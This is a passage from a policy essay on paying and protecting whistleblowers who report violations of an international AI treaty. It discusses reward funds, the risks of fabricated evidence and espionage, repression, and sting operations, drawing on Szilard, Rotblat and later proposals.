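An international fund could pay fixed bounties for confirmed information. If 40 countries each contributed $5 million a year, the fund could make ten awards of $20 million each year. In Szilard's story *The Voice of the Dolphins* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), countries put part of the money they save on weapons into a fund that compensates states for the cost of imposing sanctions. An AI treaty could finance rewards in the same way. Members should pay in advance, because a country accused of cheating would have a strong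 reason to withhold its share.

Existing reward laws may reach some of the companies that supply a state project. The National Whistleblower Center's *Political Asylum For Whistleblowers* points out that people who are not American citizens can also use these laws. If the Stop Stealing our Chips Act becomes law, a foreign clerk could claim a reward for reporting smuggled American chips at a military site.

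### Spying, fabricated evidence and repression

A government could reasonably see a foreign offer of $20 million and a new home as an attempt to recruit spies. Szilard answered that someone who helps check compliance with a treaty serves his own country, which wants others to trust it, as well as the foreign government and himself, whom a spy would also serve. This argument is convincing if the country has agreed to the scheme and means to comply. It is much less convincing if a rival makes the offer on its own, as the United States might if it rewarded Chinese researchers for exposing Chinese projects but offered Americans nothing for exposing American ones.

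Limiting what informants may reveal would help protect legitimate secrets. In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, governments may inspect informants as they send their reports, to make sure they do not reveal the positions of lawful missiles, but this shows the government who is informing. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, employees could instead tell their government if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. The government would then learn about improper questions without learning who had answered proper ones.

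The Princeton workshop report notes that independent nuclear analysts are concentrated in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that their own governments already distrust. A reward fund controlled by those governments would probably face suspicion of the same bias. It would be more credible if it paid as much for exposing violations by its largest donors as for exposing violations by anyone else.

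Large rewards also give people a reason to invent evidence, and asylum alone can be enough. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used it to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted that he had lied. Rotblat worried that rewards would encourage false reports, and that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with them. The draft AI treaty limits inspections to 20 per country. If inspectors received 50 plausible reports about one country, only five of them true, and chose 20 at random to investigate, they would expect to find two of the five violations.

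Rotblat wanted to ignore anonymous reports and penalise deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would stop many hoaxes, but it would also exclude the people with the most to fear. Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation, which removes most of the profit from lying. But a guilty state could then keep an honest informant from being paid by refusing an inspection. If the fund had other evidence, such as records of chip purchases, it could treat an unjustified refusal as partial confirmation and pay part of the reward. Asylum should not depend on confirmation, because an informant may be in danger long before inspectors reach the site.

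Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes among the safest methods, since they need no general monitoring of researchers. That is true when reporting is a right, but the duty to report that Rotblat proposed is more dangerous, because a government could prosecute a scientist for failing to denounce a colleague. Rotblat also proposed monitoring scientists' jobs and publications, which could help a government find dissidents.

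Some of the other methods on Scher's list could discourage informants. He suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit people for an illegal project. Researchers who knew about the stings might suspect that an offer of asylum was also a trap, and a repressive government could set such a trap by running a fake reporting channel. An international authority could reduce the risk by publishing its contact details widely and promising never to use its whistleblower channel for stings. But it could not stop a government from impersonating it, so an official in a secret project would still need a way to check whom she was talking to before giving her name.
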